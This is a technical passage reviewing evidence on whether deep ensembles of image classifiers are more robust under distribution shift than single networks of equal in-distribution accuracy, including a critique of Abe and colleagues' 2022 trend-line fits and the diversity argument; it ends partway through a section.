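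Similar test images may be part of the problem. The shifted Camelyon17 patches come from only ten slides, so they contain less independent information than their number suggests. Miller and colleagues simulated this by building full-sized test sets from altered copies of a smaller set of aeroplane and cat photographs. The fit had an $R^2$ of 0.66 with few originals and 0.94 with many. With such data, the usual margins of error are also too narrow, because they are calculated as if every image were an independent draw.

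Overlap between training and test images can also distort the ID score. Wildlife cameras take photographs in bursts, and version 1.0 of iWildCam-WILDS had images from the same burst in both the training set and the ID test set. On that version, fine-tuned models had similarly high ID scores, but their OOD scores varied widely. The figures in the table come from a later version, which splits the images by date.

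Even on one dataset, whether a single trend line fits depends on the corruption and the architecture. *Models Out Of Line* (Fridovich-Keil, Bartoldson and colleagues, 2022) studied CIFAR-10 networks after pruning, which removes some of a network's weights (here 50% to 95%). The linear trend did not hold for pixelation, Gaussian noise and impulse noise, which alter the medium and fine detail of an image. The three architectures could also lie on separate lines, even under simple changes in brightness or contrast.

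ID and OOD accuracy can even be negatively correlated. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten epochs. Within nearly every network, longer training went with higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy. The ID differences were small, and the pattern became obvious only when Teney and colleagues added classifiers trained with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features.

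The effect doesn't depend on those unusual extra classifiers. Teney and colleagues found inverse relations of varying strength on four of five further datasets using standard training methods. One was waterbirds, a set of bird pictures whose backgrounds are an unreliable clue to the type of bird. Relying on the background raises accuracy where the clue holds and lowers it where the clue fails.

A poor choice of baseline models can hide such a relation. When Teney and colleagues pooled all ten Camelyon17 networks and kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs, the downward trends disappeared. These classifiers had almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracies, so the plot showed a near-vertical line.

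Effective robustness is hard to interpret when the trend line slopes downwards. Suppose OOD accuracy falls by two points for each point of ID accuracy gained, and an ensemble gains one point of ID accuracy over its members but no OOD accuracy. The ensemble is then two points above the line, although it is no more accurate than its members on the shifted images.

### Models trained on different data

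A tight line for ImageNet-trained networks can still be the wrong baseline for a model with other training data. For the earlier comparison between ImageNet and CLIP models, Shi and colleagues replaced the line with a plane based on two ID accuracies. With $x$ for accuracy on ImageNet and $y$ for accuracy on a test set drawn from the CLIP models' training data, the prediction is

$$\beta(x, y) = \mathrm{expit}\big(w_x\,\mathrm{logit}(x) + w_y\,\mathrm{logit}(y) + b\big).$$

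The images in the CLIP training data have captions but no class labels, so Shi and colleagues made the second test set by automatically matching captions to ImageNet class names. They fitted $w_x$, $w_y$ and $b$ to models trained on either collection or on mixtures of the two. The values below are the average effective robustness of their CLIP models on four shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions). LAION, like YFCC, is a collection of captioned images.

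| CLIP training data | Models | ImageNet as the only ID test | Both ID tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| YFCC | 13 | 2.59 points | 0.77 points |
| LAION | 14 | 5.96 points | 0.00 points |

Replacing a single line with the two-test formula improved the fit most on ImageNet-R in the comparison with LAION. $R^2$ rose from 0.216 to 0.982, and the average error fell from 9.23 to 1.32 points.

These results show that measuring ID accuracy on ImageNet alone exaggerates CLIP's effective robustness, but they don't prove that the true value is zero. A model's pair of ID accuracies is also a strong clue to which data it was trained on, so the formula may count some real difference in robustness between the two kinds of training data as part of the baseline. Shi and colleagues tested released OpenCLIP models that were not used in the fit. For those trained on LAION, average effective robustness fell from 22.59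 points to 1.30, but on ImageNet-R they remained 7.49 points above the prediction.

Shi and colleagues do not intend their formula to replace the single trend line when all the models share a training set, which can be the case for an ordinary deep ensemble and its baseline.

### Rising above the line during training

Stopping fine-tuning early can also put a model above the line. Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, took networks pretrained on large image collections, fine-tuned them on ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and measured ID and OOD accuracy after every epoch. Effective robustness rose, peaked and then declined. On ImageNetV2 it had vanished by the end of training, although ID and OOD accuracy both kept rising as it fell. Networks trained from random weights never rose significantly above the line.

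None of the remedies they tried preserved effective robustness at high accuracy. For one network, they mixed ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. When the network reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, it still had 63% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 39% without the mixing, but its effective robustness was no higher. Training on only the hardest CIFAR-10 images raised effective robustness but lowered accuracy.

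At their peak, the pretrained networks did not meet Mania and Sra's condition that better models get right nearly everything weaker ones do. Every standard model in the comparison got the same 4.8% of ImageNet test images wrong. The most accurate of the effectively robust networks got about a tenth of those right, 237 images from 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues saw no pattern in them. This fits the idea that a model leaves the line by getting different images right. But a fine-tuned CLIP model also had higher dominance probabilities than the standard models and almost no effective robustness, so unusual predictions are not enough. Disagreement among an ensemble's members therefore does not show that the ensemble is above the line.

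Random guessing can also lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues describe a classifier that ignores some images and guesses their labels at random. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a curve that Andreassen and colleagues fitted to standard models predicts 87.8% on CIFAR-10.1. If the network guesses among the ten classes on half of all images, these accuracies drop to 52.5% and 48.9%. The curve predicts only 40.4% on CIFAR-10.1 for a model with 52.5% on CIFAR-10, so the guessing classifier has 8.5 points of effective robustness. This effect matters little for ensembles because they usually raise ID accuracy, while guessing lowers it.

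### Does robustness on one shift predict it on another?

In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models from the OPT and OLMo2 families, with 2.7 to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to judge the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether the second follows from the first. They used a few dozen examples, 128 at most, from either the MNLI or SNLI dataset, then tested checkpoints from each training run on seven other datasets.

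For each shifted dataset $d$, they fitted a curve $f^d$ that predicts OOD accuracy from ID accuracy, and recorded how far each checkpoint $t$ was from it:

$$e_t^d = s_t^{\mathrm{OOD},d} - f^d\big(s_t^{\mathrm{ID}}\big).$$

Here $s$ is accuracy. The residual $e_t^d$ is a form of effective robustness, but its baseline comes from checkpoints of one model instead of from many models. Boglioni and colleagues then correlated the residuals on one shifted dataset with those on another. A positive correlation would mean that checkpoints above the curve on one dataset tend to be above the curve on the other.

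The correlations followed no general pattern. They were positive for some pairs of datasets and negative for others, and the sign for a given pair could change from one model to another. Correlations were not stronger in larger models. Part of this may be noise, since many of the accuracies were near the 50% expected from guessing. The largest OPT model, for instance, scored 86.0% on MNLI after training on SNLI but 49.7% on PAWS, another dataset in the study. The study also covers only one task, and checkpoints of a single model are a poor substitute for separately trained ones. The results are weak evidence that robustness fails to transfer, and they do not support assuming that it does.

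When Andreassen and colleagues fine-tuned one large network on ImageNet, it ended on the trend line for ImageNetV2 but remained above it for ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Because the result can depend on the test set, a general claim about ensembles needs evidence from several shifted test sets.

### What a fair test of ensembles needs

The ensemble's members and the baseline models should have the same training data, including any pretraining data. If the members are fine-tuned, the baseline should be single models fine-tuned to a similar stage, because a single model partway through fine-tuning can be above the trend line without any averaging.

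For the trend line to be a fair baseline, the single models used to fit it must reach the ensemble's ID accuracy. The ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, and training on less data or for less time only adds models to the lower part of the line. The fit therefore also needs larger or better-trained single networks, preferably including some from the members' architectural family. Without them, the line must be extrapolated to the ensemble's accuracy, where a small error in the slope can look like robustness.

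The shift's trend line must also be tight, with little scatter in percentage points near the ensemble's accuracy. ImageNetV2, CINIC-10 and the recreated CIFAR-10 test sets are good candidates, but Camelyon17 is not. CIFAR-10.1 has a tight line but too few images to reliably detect a gain of one percentage point or less. Averaging over all the corruptions in CIFAR-10-C mixes those with tight trends, such as fog, with those with loose trends, such as Gaussian noise, so researchers should fit a line for each corruption and report the results separately. Miller and colleagues found that trends were more linear on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C for every corruption they compared, so ImageNet-C is the better of the two for testing ensembles on corrupted images.

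## Ensembles and single models compared on the same trend line

In the most direct comparison, Abe and colleagues (2022) plotted the errors of hundreds of ensembles and single networks on in-distribution and shifted images. They found that the ensembles fell along the same trend line as the single networks and concluded that deep ensembles have no effective robustness. Their results are strong evidence against a large advantage for ensembles, but because of problems with the published fits, they don't rule out an advantage of about one percentage point.

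### How the comparison worked

Abe and colleagues reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues' collection, which cover 32 architectures with two to five random seeds each. For ImageNet, they reused the 78 standard models from Taori and colleagues' study, one per architecture. They also added 13 sets of five networks. Within each set, the networks differ only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. Ten sets are for CIFAR-10 and include ResNets, WideResNets, VGGs and DenseNets. The other three are for ImageNet and consist of AlexNets, ResNet-50s and ResNet-101s.

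Each ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of four members. Each architecture has a set of five networks, and leaving out one at a time gives five homogeneous ensembles. For the heterogeneous ensembles, Abe and colleagues sorted the reused models into bins by ID accuracy and drew four at random from one bin, so the members are about equally accurate but can differ in architecture and training recipe.

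The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 for the CIFAR-10 models, and ImageNetV2 and parts of ImageNet-C for the ImageNet models. For each shift, the researchers plotted 0-1 error (the share of wrong answers) on the shifted data against 0-1 error on in-distribution data. They fitted separate straight lines to the single models and the ensembles. Because the plots show error, effectively robust ensembles would have a lower line than the single models.

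### The fits for accuracy

The paper's appendix gives these results for 0-1 error:

| Shift | Models | Number | Coefficient (standard error) | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | Single | 93 | 0.105 (0.002) | 0.994 |
| | Ensembles | 274 | 0.101 (0.001) | 0.995 |
| | All together | 367 | 0.102 (0.001) | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 to a shifted set | Single | 54 | 0.029 (0.006) | 0.883 |
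| | Ensembles | 380 | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.848 |
| | All together | 434 | 0.038 (0.002) | 0.853 |

The ImageNetV2 result is the stronger of the two. A single line through all 367 models fits as well as separate lines for single models and ensembles, so knowing whether a model is an ensemble barely improves the prediction.

The CIFAR-10 fits are looser, partly because the models' ID errors span a narrower range, which by itself lowers $R^2$. The errors run from roughly 4% to 7% in the plot for CIFAR-10.1, while the ImageNet models' errors run from about 20% to 50%.

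Abe and colleagues write that the coefficients of the lines differ by at most 1%. For CIFAR-10 the coefficients are 0.029 and 0.039, so 1% must mean one percentage point of error. A one-point advantage would be well worth having, and agreement to within one point does not rule it out.

### Pairs with similar accuracy

A simpler check is to find a single network that matches an ensemble on in-distribution data and compare the two under shift. A ResNet-18 ensemble scored 94.26% on CIFAR-10, and a wider single network, WideResNet-18-4, averaged 94.28%. On CIFAR-10.1, the shifted test set, the ensemble scored 86.10% and the single network 86.26%, a difference of about three images out of 2,000.

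The paper also gives accuracies for some less closely matched models. The last column of the table below shows each ensemble's distance from a straight line through the two single networks tested on the same shift. These distances are only a rough guide because each line is based on just two networks.

| Shifted test set | Model | CIFAR-10 | Shifted set | Distance from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
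| CIFAR-10.1 | WideResNet-18-4, single | 94.28% | 86.26% | (baseline) |
| | WideResNet-18, single | 92.77% | 84.61% | (baseline) |
| | ResNet-18 ensemble | 94.26% | 86.10% | −0.1 points |
| | VGG-11 ensemble | 93.72% | 84.12% | −1.5 points |
| CINIC-10 | WideResNet-18-4, single | 94.32% | 68.84% | (baseline) |
| | WideResNet-18-2, single | 93.93% | 68.59% | (baseline) |
| | VGG-11 ensemble | 93.44% | 67.88% | −0.4 points |
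| | GoogleNet ensemble | 93.68% | 69.10% | +0.7 points |

The VGG-11 ensemble was almost a percentage point more accurate than the plain WideResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but half a point less accurate on CIFAR-10.1. The GoogleNet ensemble was more accurate than both single networks on CINIC-10, although it was less accurate than either on in-distribution images. Three of the four ensembles are below their trend line and one is above it, so there is no sign of a general advantage for ensembles.

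These pairs cannot rule out a small effect, however. If only one of the ResNet-18 ensemble and the WideResNet is right on 6% of the CIFAR-10.1 images, the 95% margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 1.1 points, even though both were tested on the same images. The models in each pair also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of ensembling. The VGG-11 ensemble may be below the trend line because single VGG-11 networks are, and the appendix does not list the members' scores next to the ensemble's.

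### Mixed architectures and implicit ensembles

Members with different architectures might make more varied mistakes, which could put an ensemble above the trend line. Abe and colleagues found that their heterogeneous ensembles followed the same trends as the homogeneous ones. This is evidence that mixing architectures alone does not improve effective robustness. But all the members shared a training set, and the binning excluded ensembles that combine strong and weak models.

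Implicit ensembles, which imitate an ensemble within one network, also fell on the line. The two kinds tested were MC Dropout and MIMO (multiple-input multiple-output). A MIMO network learns to classify several images at once, then at test time receives copies of the same image and averages its answers. The comparison included few implicit ensembles: two MC Dropout and ten MIMO models for ImageNet, all based on ResNet-50, and three of each for CIFAR-10, all based on WideResNet-28.

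The paper lists BatchEnsemble among the implicit ensembles it tested, but by these counts none of the tested models was a BatchEnsemble. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble's members make very similar predictions. On CIFAR-10, the average divergence between the members and their mean prediction was 0.002, against 0.037 for a full deep ensemble. Under severe corruption, the values were 0.008 and 0.176. If the members predict nearly the same thing, averaging them changes little, and the result should behave like a single network. Members might vary more in larger BatchEnsembles, since this experiment used smaller networks and much shorter training than the original BatchEnsemble work.

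MC Dropout fit the trend less closely in the same experiment. It was half a point less accurate than the single network on clean images but two points more accurate under severe corruption. If the trend line slopes upwards, MC Dropout is therefore more than two points further above it than the single network is. This may not be an effect of averaging, because dropout also changes how the network trains. A fairer comparison would use the same dropout-trained network with dropout turned off at test time. The corrupted score also includes some corruptions that have no tight trend line.

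### Log-likelihood and Brier score

Many claims for the robustness of ensembles concern their predicted probabilities rather than their accuracy. Abe and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with two measures that score the whole list of probabilities. If $p_c$ is the predicted probability of class $c$ and $y$ is the correct class, then for one image

$$\mathrm{NLL} = -\ln p_y, \qquad \mathrm{Brier} = (1-p_y)^2 + \sum_{c \neq y} p_c^2.$$

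NLL is negative log-likelihood, and lower is better for both measures. NLL penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily because it grows without limit as $p_y$ approaches zero.

An ensemble's NLL and Brier score are never worse than the average of its members' scores. In the earlier example of three networks and a cat picture, the members' average NLL is 0.64 and the ensemble's is 0.60, while the Brier score falls from 0.38 to 0.34. This holds for every image, familiar or shifted. Beating the members' average under shift is therefore not evidence of special robustness, and testing for it with these measures requires a trend line, just as it does with accuracy.

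The next table shows the share of variance that the lines explained. It includes rESCE, a measure of calibration defined in the next subsection.

| Measure | CIFAR-10: single | CIFAR-10: ensembles | ImageNetV2: single | ImageNetV2: ensembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.984 | 0.991 |
| Brier score | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.985 | 0.991 |
| rESCE | 0.632 | 0.801 | 0.090 | 0.113 |

Abe and colleagues found no discernible difference between ensembles and single models in NLL or Brier score, although the relationship was less linear for NLL than for accuracy. The matched ResNet-18 ensemble and WideResNet-18-4 also had almost the same Brier scores, about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1.

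The newer results from Zamyatin and colleagues fit this pattern. Their single network's NLL rose from 0.237 on clean CIFAR-10 images to 2.545 under severe corruption, while their deep ensemble's rose from 0.152 to 1.682. That is a 10.7-fold increase for the single network and an 11.1-fold increase for the ensemble, compared with 10.2-fold for BatchEnsemble and 9.8-fold for MC Dropout. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but if single networks' NLL under corruption is generally proportional to their NLL on clean images, the ensemble's lower NLL on clean images would predict its lower NLL under corruption.

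### Calibration

Calibration is harder to judge because single models often have no clear trend. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. With $|B_m|$ for the number of predictions in bin $m$ and $n$ for the total,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

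Abe and colleagues found little correlation between single models' ECE on familiar and shifted data. They relied instead on rESCE, the root of the expected squared calibration error, which squares the gaps before averaging and takes the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{rESCE} = \sqrt{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}.$$

On CIFAR-10 the trend was usable, and ensembles did no better than single models with similar in-distribution calibration. On ImageNetV2, the models split into two groups by architecture, one well calibrated under shift and the other poorly calibrated. A single line fitted to both groups explains only about a tenth of the variance, so it is a poor baseline for measuring effective robustness, and the comparison shows only that the ensembles overlap with the single models.

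The study's exception is ECE on CIFAR-10.1, where Abe and colleagues found that ensembles had some effective robustness. On CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, most ensembles overlapped with the single models.

The exception may arise because ECE treats overconfidence and underconfidence alike. In a hypothetical example, a single network and an ensemble are both right on 95% of familiar images, with average confidences of 97% and 93%. If all the predictions go into one bin, both have an ECE of two points. Under shift, both drop to 86% accuracy and lose four points of confidence, so the network's ECE rises to seven points and the ensemble's to three. The ensemble would look effectively robust only because it started out underconfident, which averaging tends to cause. It is unclear whether this happened on CIFAR-10.1, and the result is too isolated to support a general claim about calibration.

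Researchers also disagree about whether ensembling improves calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) cites studies in which it did, and others in which a deep ensemble was not necessarily better calibrated than its members. The paper includes ensembles in its own experiments because of this conflict.

### Heavy corruption

Abe and colleagues also plotted the ImageNet models under brightness, contrast, fog and Gaussian noise, each at severities 1, 3 and 5. At high severities, the single models no longer followed a clear line. The ensembles still overlapped heavily with them, so Abe and colleagues infer that the ensembles' lack of effective robustness does not depend on whatever makes models follow a tight trend line.

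This inference is weaker than the result for ImageNetV2. When single models with the same ID accuracy differ by many points under shift, an ensemble can beat their average by several points and still fall within their range. Overlap shows only that some single models do as well as the ensembles. To find a gain from averaging in such scattered data, researchers would have to compare each ensemble with its own members and with single networks of the same family and ID accuracy.

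Averaging can certainly raise accuracy a good deal under heavy corruption. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) reports these ImageNet-C accuracies:

| Severity | Single model | Deep ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.44% | 73.11% | 2.7 points |
| 2 | 63.31% | 66.59% | 3.3 points |
| 3 | 56.57% | 60.43% | 3.9 points |
| 4 | 45.10% | 49.50% | 4.4 points |
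| 5 | 31.97% | 35.97% | 4.0 points |

Part of the increase comes from measuring the gain in percentage points. If the ensemble's advantage at severity 1 stayed the same size on the probit scale, it would be 3.1 points at severity 4, but the actual gain was 4.4. The remaining 1.3 points could be effective robustness, or the trend lines could be steeper for severe corruptions, in which case a better single network would gain just as much. Without a trend line, the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

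### Problems with the published fits

In Abe and colleagues' appendix, the tables of fits for CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10 are identical to the last digit. Two different test sets would not produce the same fits, so one of the tables must be a mistake.

The "coefficient" column also needs care, because its values cannot be the slopes of the lines. In a straight-line fit to $n$ models, the t-statistic of the slope (the slope divided by its standard error) satisfies

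$$t^2 = \frac{R^2\,(n-2)}{1-R^2}.$$

This gives a $t$ of about 120 for the 93 single ImageNet models and about 20 for the 54 single CIFAR-10 models, but the table has 43 and 5. A slope of 0.105 would also be implausibly small for ImageNetV2, since a model with 30 points more error on ImageNet would have only about three points more on ImageNetV2. The values make much more sense as intercepts, the error each line predicts under distribution shift for a model with no in-distribution error.

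If the coefficients are intercepts, the duplicated numbers probably belong to CIFAR-10.1, and the CINIC-10 table is wrong. Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10.1 predicts 96.3% accuracy for a model that is perfect on CIFAR-10, which is an error of 0.037. The combined fit in the duplicated table has a coefficient of 0.038. That value does not suit CINIC-10, where the VGG-11 ensemble had errors of 6.56% on CIFAR-10 and 32.12% under shift. A line with an intercept of 3.8% would need a slope above 4 to reach that point, but between the two WideResNets, shifted accuracy rose by less than a point for each point of ID accuracy. If the CINIC-10 table is wrong, the claim that ensembles follow the single-model trend on CINIC-10 is supported only by the plot, with no published fit.

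If the coefficients are intercepts, they do not give the gap between ensembles and single models at the accuracies the models have. On ImageNetV2, the ensembles' intercept is lower by 0.004, or 0.4 points of error. With equal slopes, that would be 0.4 points of effective robustness, but if the ensembles' slope were higher by 0.017, the gap would be zero at an ID error of 24%. On CIFAR-10.1, the ensembles' intercept is 1 point higher, which would put them at a disadvantage if the slopes were equal. Its 95% margin is about 1.2 points, however, so this is not evidence of harm either. Calculating the gaps would require the slopes, which the appendix does not report.

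The paper does not explain why its CIFAR-10 fits include 54 single models when the 137 reused networks and 50 new ones should make 187. For ImageNet, the 78 standard models and 15 added networks do add up to the 93 reported.

### How large a gain could have gone unnoticed

The fits for all ImageNet models together allow a rough estimate. Suppose that the models' ImageNetV2 errors have a standard deviation of seven points (an assumption, since the paper doesn't report it), and that every ensemble is $\delta$ points better than the single-model line predicts. If a share $q$ of all the models are ensembles, fitting one line to everything lowers $R^2$ by about

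$$\frac{q(1-q)\,\delta^2}{7^2}.$$

With 274 ensembles among 367 models, a uniform ensemble gain of one point over the trend line would lower the combined fit's $R^2$ by about 0.004. The combined fit is no worse than the separate ones, so such a gain is unlikely. A gain of 0.3 points would lower $R^2$ by only 0.0003, too little to show in the three decimals Abe and colleagues report.

The estimate is much less informative about ordinary deep ensembles, whose members share an architecture. The three added ImageNet architectures yield 15 of these homogeneous ensembles, so the other 259 are apparently heterogeneous. If only the 15 had a one-point gain, the combined $R^2$ would fall by less than 0.001. The tables therefore do not rule out a one-point gain for the ensembles most researchers use. The evidence on those ensembles comes from the plots, where a one-point gain would look small on an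 axis that covers tens of points.

The ensembles also share members, so they provide less independent evidence than their number suggests. Any two of the five ensembles from one architecture share three of their four members, so the 15 homogeneous ImageNet ensembles are closer to three observations than to 15. The heterogeneous ensembles overlap too. If all 259 draw on the 78 standard models, each model belongs to about 13 of them on average. This overlap does not itself hide a gain, but it makes the standard errors too small and the result dependent on a few architectures.

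Unlike Taori and colleagues, Abe and colleagues fitted their lines to untransformed errors. This choice is more likely to create a false gain for the most accurate models than to hide a real one, as with Recht and colleagues' CIFAR-10 line. The effect should be small for models with similar accuracy, but a probit or logit fit would remove the doubt.

The choice of models is a more serious limit. The architectures range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, and none of the networks was pretrained on other data. Every explicit ensemble has four members, so we can't tell from the study whether a much larger ensemble would depart from the trend line. Computing time may explain some of these choices, since Abe and colleagues estimate that training each ImageNet network took 48 hours of it. Their results are good evidence about convolutional networks of that period but much weaker evidence about large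 pretrained models.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the trend-line comparison with newer models or overturned it. Recent work mostly compares an ensemble with its members. The MC Dropout result and Sørensen and colleagues' results on sleep recordings come closest to contrary evidence, though neither includes a trend line. On the sleep recordings, ensembles did better under shift than weight-averaged networks with similar ID scores.

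Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, tested a cheaper kind of ensemble on more modern networks. Pleiss was also one of the researchers on the 2022 study. An asymmetric duo combines a large model with a much smaller one, for example a ConvNeXt-Base with 89 million parameters and a network with 9 million. The duo's prediction comes from a weighted sum of the two models' logits (here, the scores that a network converts into probabilities):

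$$f_{\mathrm{duo}}(x) = T_{\mathrm{large}}\,f_{\mathrm{large}}(x) + T_{\mathrm{small}}\,f_{\mathrm{small}}(x).$$

The weights $T_{\mathrm{large}}$ and $T_{\mathrm{small}}$ minimise NLL on validation data. When the small model added at least 10% to the computation, duos were consistently more accurate than the large model alone, including on ImageNetV2. With equal weights, adding a very small model could make the predictions worse.

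These gains are compatible with the 2022 result because Zhou and colleagues compare each duo with its larger member, not with a single network of the same ID accuracy. They also find that larger single models tend to be more accurate on both ID and shifted data, so some of those models might match a duo on both. Abe and colleagues did not test ensembles like these duos, which combine models of unequal accuracy using learned weights.

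Zhou and colleagues also note that ensembles gain much less when their members are fine-tuned from a pretrained model than when they are trained from scratch. Members that start from the same pretrained weights tend to be too similar. Such ensembles may gain little on either in-distribution or shifted data, but only a trend line can show whether the gain under shift is larger than expected.

A theoretical result from 2023 can look like an argument for ensembles, though it points towards the line. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) considers a setting like Miller and colleagues' toy problem, where the trend on the probit scale has slope $\alpha/\gamma$. It defines the gap of a classifier $g$ as

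$$\mathcal{G}(g) = \left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{OOD}}(g)\big) - \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{ID}}(g)\big)\right|$$

and states that an ensemble's gap is no larger than the average gap of its members. The paper presents this as an advantage of ensembles. But the gap is an absolute value, so it is just as large for a model above the line as for one equally far below it. If the members are below the line, a smaller gap is an improvement. If they are above it, the same result limits how far above it the ensemble can be. Either way, the ensemble cannot be further from the line than its members are on average, which agrees with what Abe and colleagues saw in their plots.

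### Choosing between an ensemble and a larger network

Abe and colleagues describe ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network on both in-distribution and shifted data. They argue that an appropriately chosen single model can provide the same benefits, though they accept that training one to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. The choice may therefore depend on the budget for training and running the models. They also warn against assuming that an ensemble has overcome the weaknesses of single networks under shift. They limit these conclusions to neural networks and suspect that ensembles of weaker models, such as decision trees, may behave differently.

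The argument is most useful when a better single network exists. A team with an ensemble of ResNet-18s can instead train a WideResNet and expect about the same accuracy under shift. But if the ensemble already consists of the best networks available, it may be the only practical way to reach its level of accuracy, even if it has no effective robustness.

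## Whether disagreement among members adds robustness

Researchers often explain the success of deep ensembles under distribution shift by the diversity of their members. The argument runs like this:

1. Averaging helps on inputs where the members' predictions differ.
2. Members' predictions differ more on shifted data than on familiar data.
3. Averaging therefore helps more on shifted data.
4. Ensembles are therefore more robust than single networks.

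Evidence supports both premises, that ensembles benefit from disagreement among their members and that members disagree more under shift. *Popular Ensemble Methods* (2011), an experimental comparison of ways to build ensembles, notes that combining identical classifiers gains nothing. It also cites a 1995 proof by Krogh and Vedelsby that splits an ensemble's error into the average error of its members and a term for their disagreement. The members of Zamyatin and colleagues' deep ensemble diverged far more on severely corrupted images than on clean ones.

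The conclusion about robustness does not follow, however, because better single networks can also gain more under shift than on familiar data. Suppose the members lie on the trend line $\beta$ with ID accuracy $a$, and averaging adds $\Delta_{\mathrm{ID}}$ to their ID accuracy and $\Delta_{\mathrm{OOD}}$ to their OOD accuracy. The ensemble's effective robustness is then

$$\rho = \Delta_{\mathrm{OOD}} - \big[\beta(a + \Delta_{\mathrm{ID}}) - \beta(a)\big].$$

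Suppose an ensemble's members lie on a trend line with a slope of 1.7 and score 93.0% on familiar data and 84.5% on shifted data. Averaging their predictions raises the scores to 94.0% and 86.2%. The gain is larger under shift, but the trend line predicts the same 1.7-point gain for a single network that improves from 93.0% to 94.0%, so the ensemble has no effective robustness. The argument therefore also needs the premise that disagreement raises accuracy under shift by more than the trend line predicts.

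### What disagreement guarantees

For the Brier score, the benefit of averaging is exactly the variance of the members' predictions. Let $t_c$ be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let $f_i^{(c)}$ be the probability that member $i$ gives to class $c$. For each class,

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(f_i^{(c)}-t_c\big)^2 = \big(\bar f^{(c)}-t_c\big)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(f_i^{(c)}-\bar f^{(c)}\big)^2.$$

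Adding up the classes gives

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathrm{Brier}(f_i) - \mathrm{Brier}(\bar f) = \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

Abe and colleagues (2022) reverse the sign of the left-hand side in their main text, which would mean that an ensemble does worse than its average member. The last line of the derivation in their appendix has the correct sign.

In the earlier example of three networks and a cat picture, averaging improves the Brier score by 0.043. This is the sum of the variances of the members' "cat" and "dog" probabilities. The variance for "deer" is zero because the members agree on it.

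The variance does not depend on the correct label. If the picture shows a dog, the members' average Brier score is 0.778 and the ensemble's is 0.735, so averaging again improves the score by 0.043. But the ensemble still answers "cat", which is now wrong, while member 3 was right, so averaging reduces accuracy on this image from one in three to zero. Accuracy depends only on which class gets the highest probability, so disagreement can lower it as well as raise it.

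Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, examine how much worse a majority vote, in which each member votes for its top class, can do than the average member. The vote can be wrong almost twice as often. Suppose 51 of an ensemble's 101 members give the same wrong answer on 30% of images, and every other answer is right. The members' average error is then about 15%, but the vote's error is 30%.

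To exclude such cases, Theisen and colleagues introduce a condition called competence. Let $W$ be the share of members that are wrong on an image. An ensemble is competent if, for every $t$ between 0 and ½,

$$P\big(t \le W < \tfrac12\big) \;\ge\; P\big(\tfrac12 \le W \le 1-t\big).$$

An ensemble is competent, roughly, if narrow wins for the right answer are at least as common as narrow losses. A competent ensemble's vote is at least as accurate as its average member. Theisen and colleagues found that a wide range of models and tasks met this condition on held-out data.

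Severe distribution shift can break the competence condition. At $t=0$, the condition requires that, on at least half the images, more than half the members are right. The deep ensemble tested on ImageNet-C in the previous section had an accuracy of 36% at the highest severity, and a vote among its members would be unlikely to reach 50%. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee there, although averaging still added four points. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on fair classification with little data, informally describes competence as the ensemble being at least as good as its average member. Competence implies this property, but the ImageNet-C example suggests that an ensemble can have the property without being competent.

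The theorem also applies to votes, whereas deep ensembles average probabilities. Under averaging, even a competent ensemble could lose accuracy if one very confident member outweighed the rest, though in practice averaging nearly always helps.

### Disagreement at equal uncertainty

Members might disagree more on shifted images because the images are unfamiliar, or only because more of them are hard. To separate these explanations, Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the individual members were equally uncertain. They measured a prediction's uncertainty as

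$$U(f) = 1 - \sum_{c}\big(f^{(c)}\big)^2,$$

which is zero when all the probability is on one class. The ensemble's uncertainty is the members' average uncertainty plus the variance of their predictions:

$$U(\bar f) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} U(f_i) + \mathrm{Var}(f).$$

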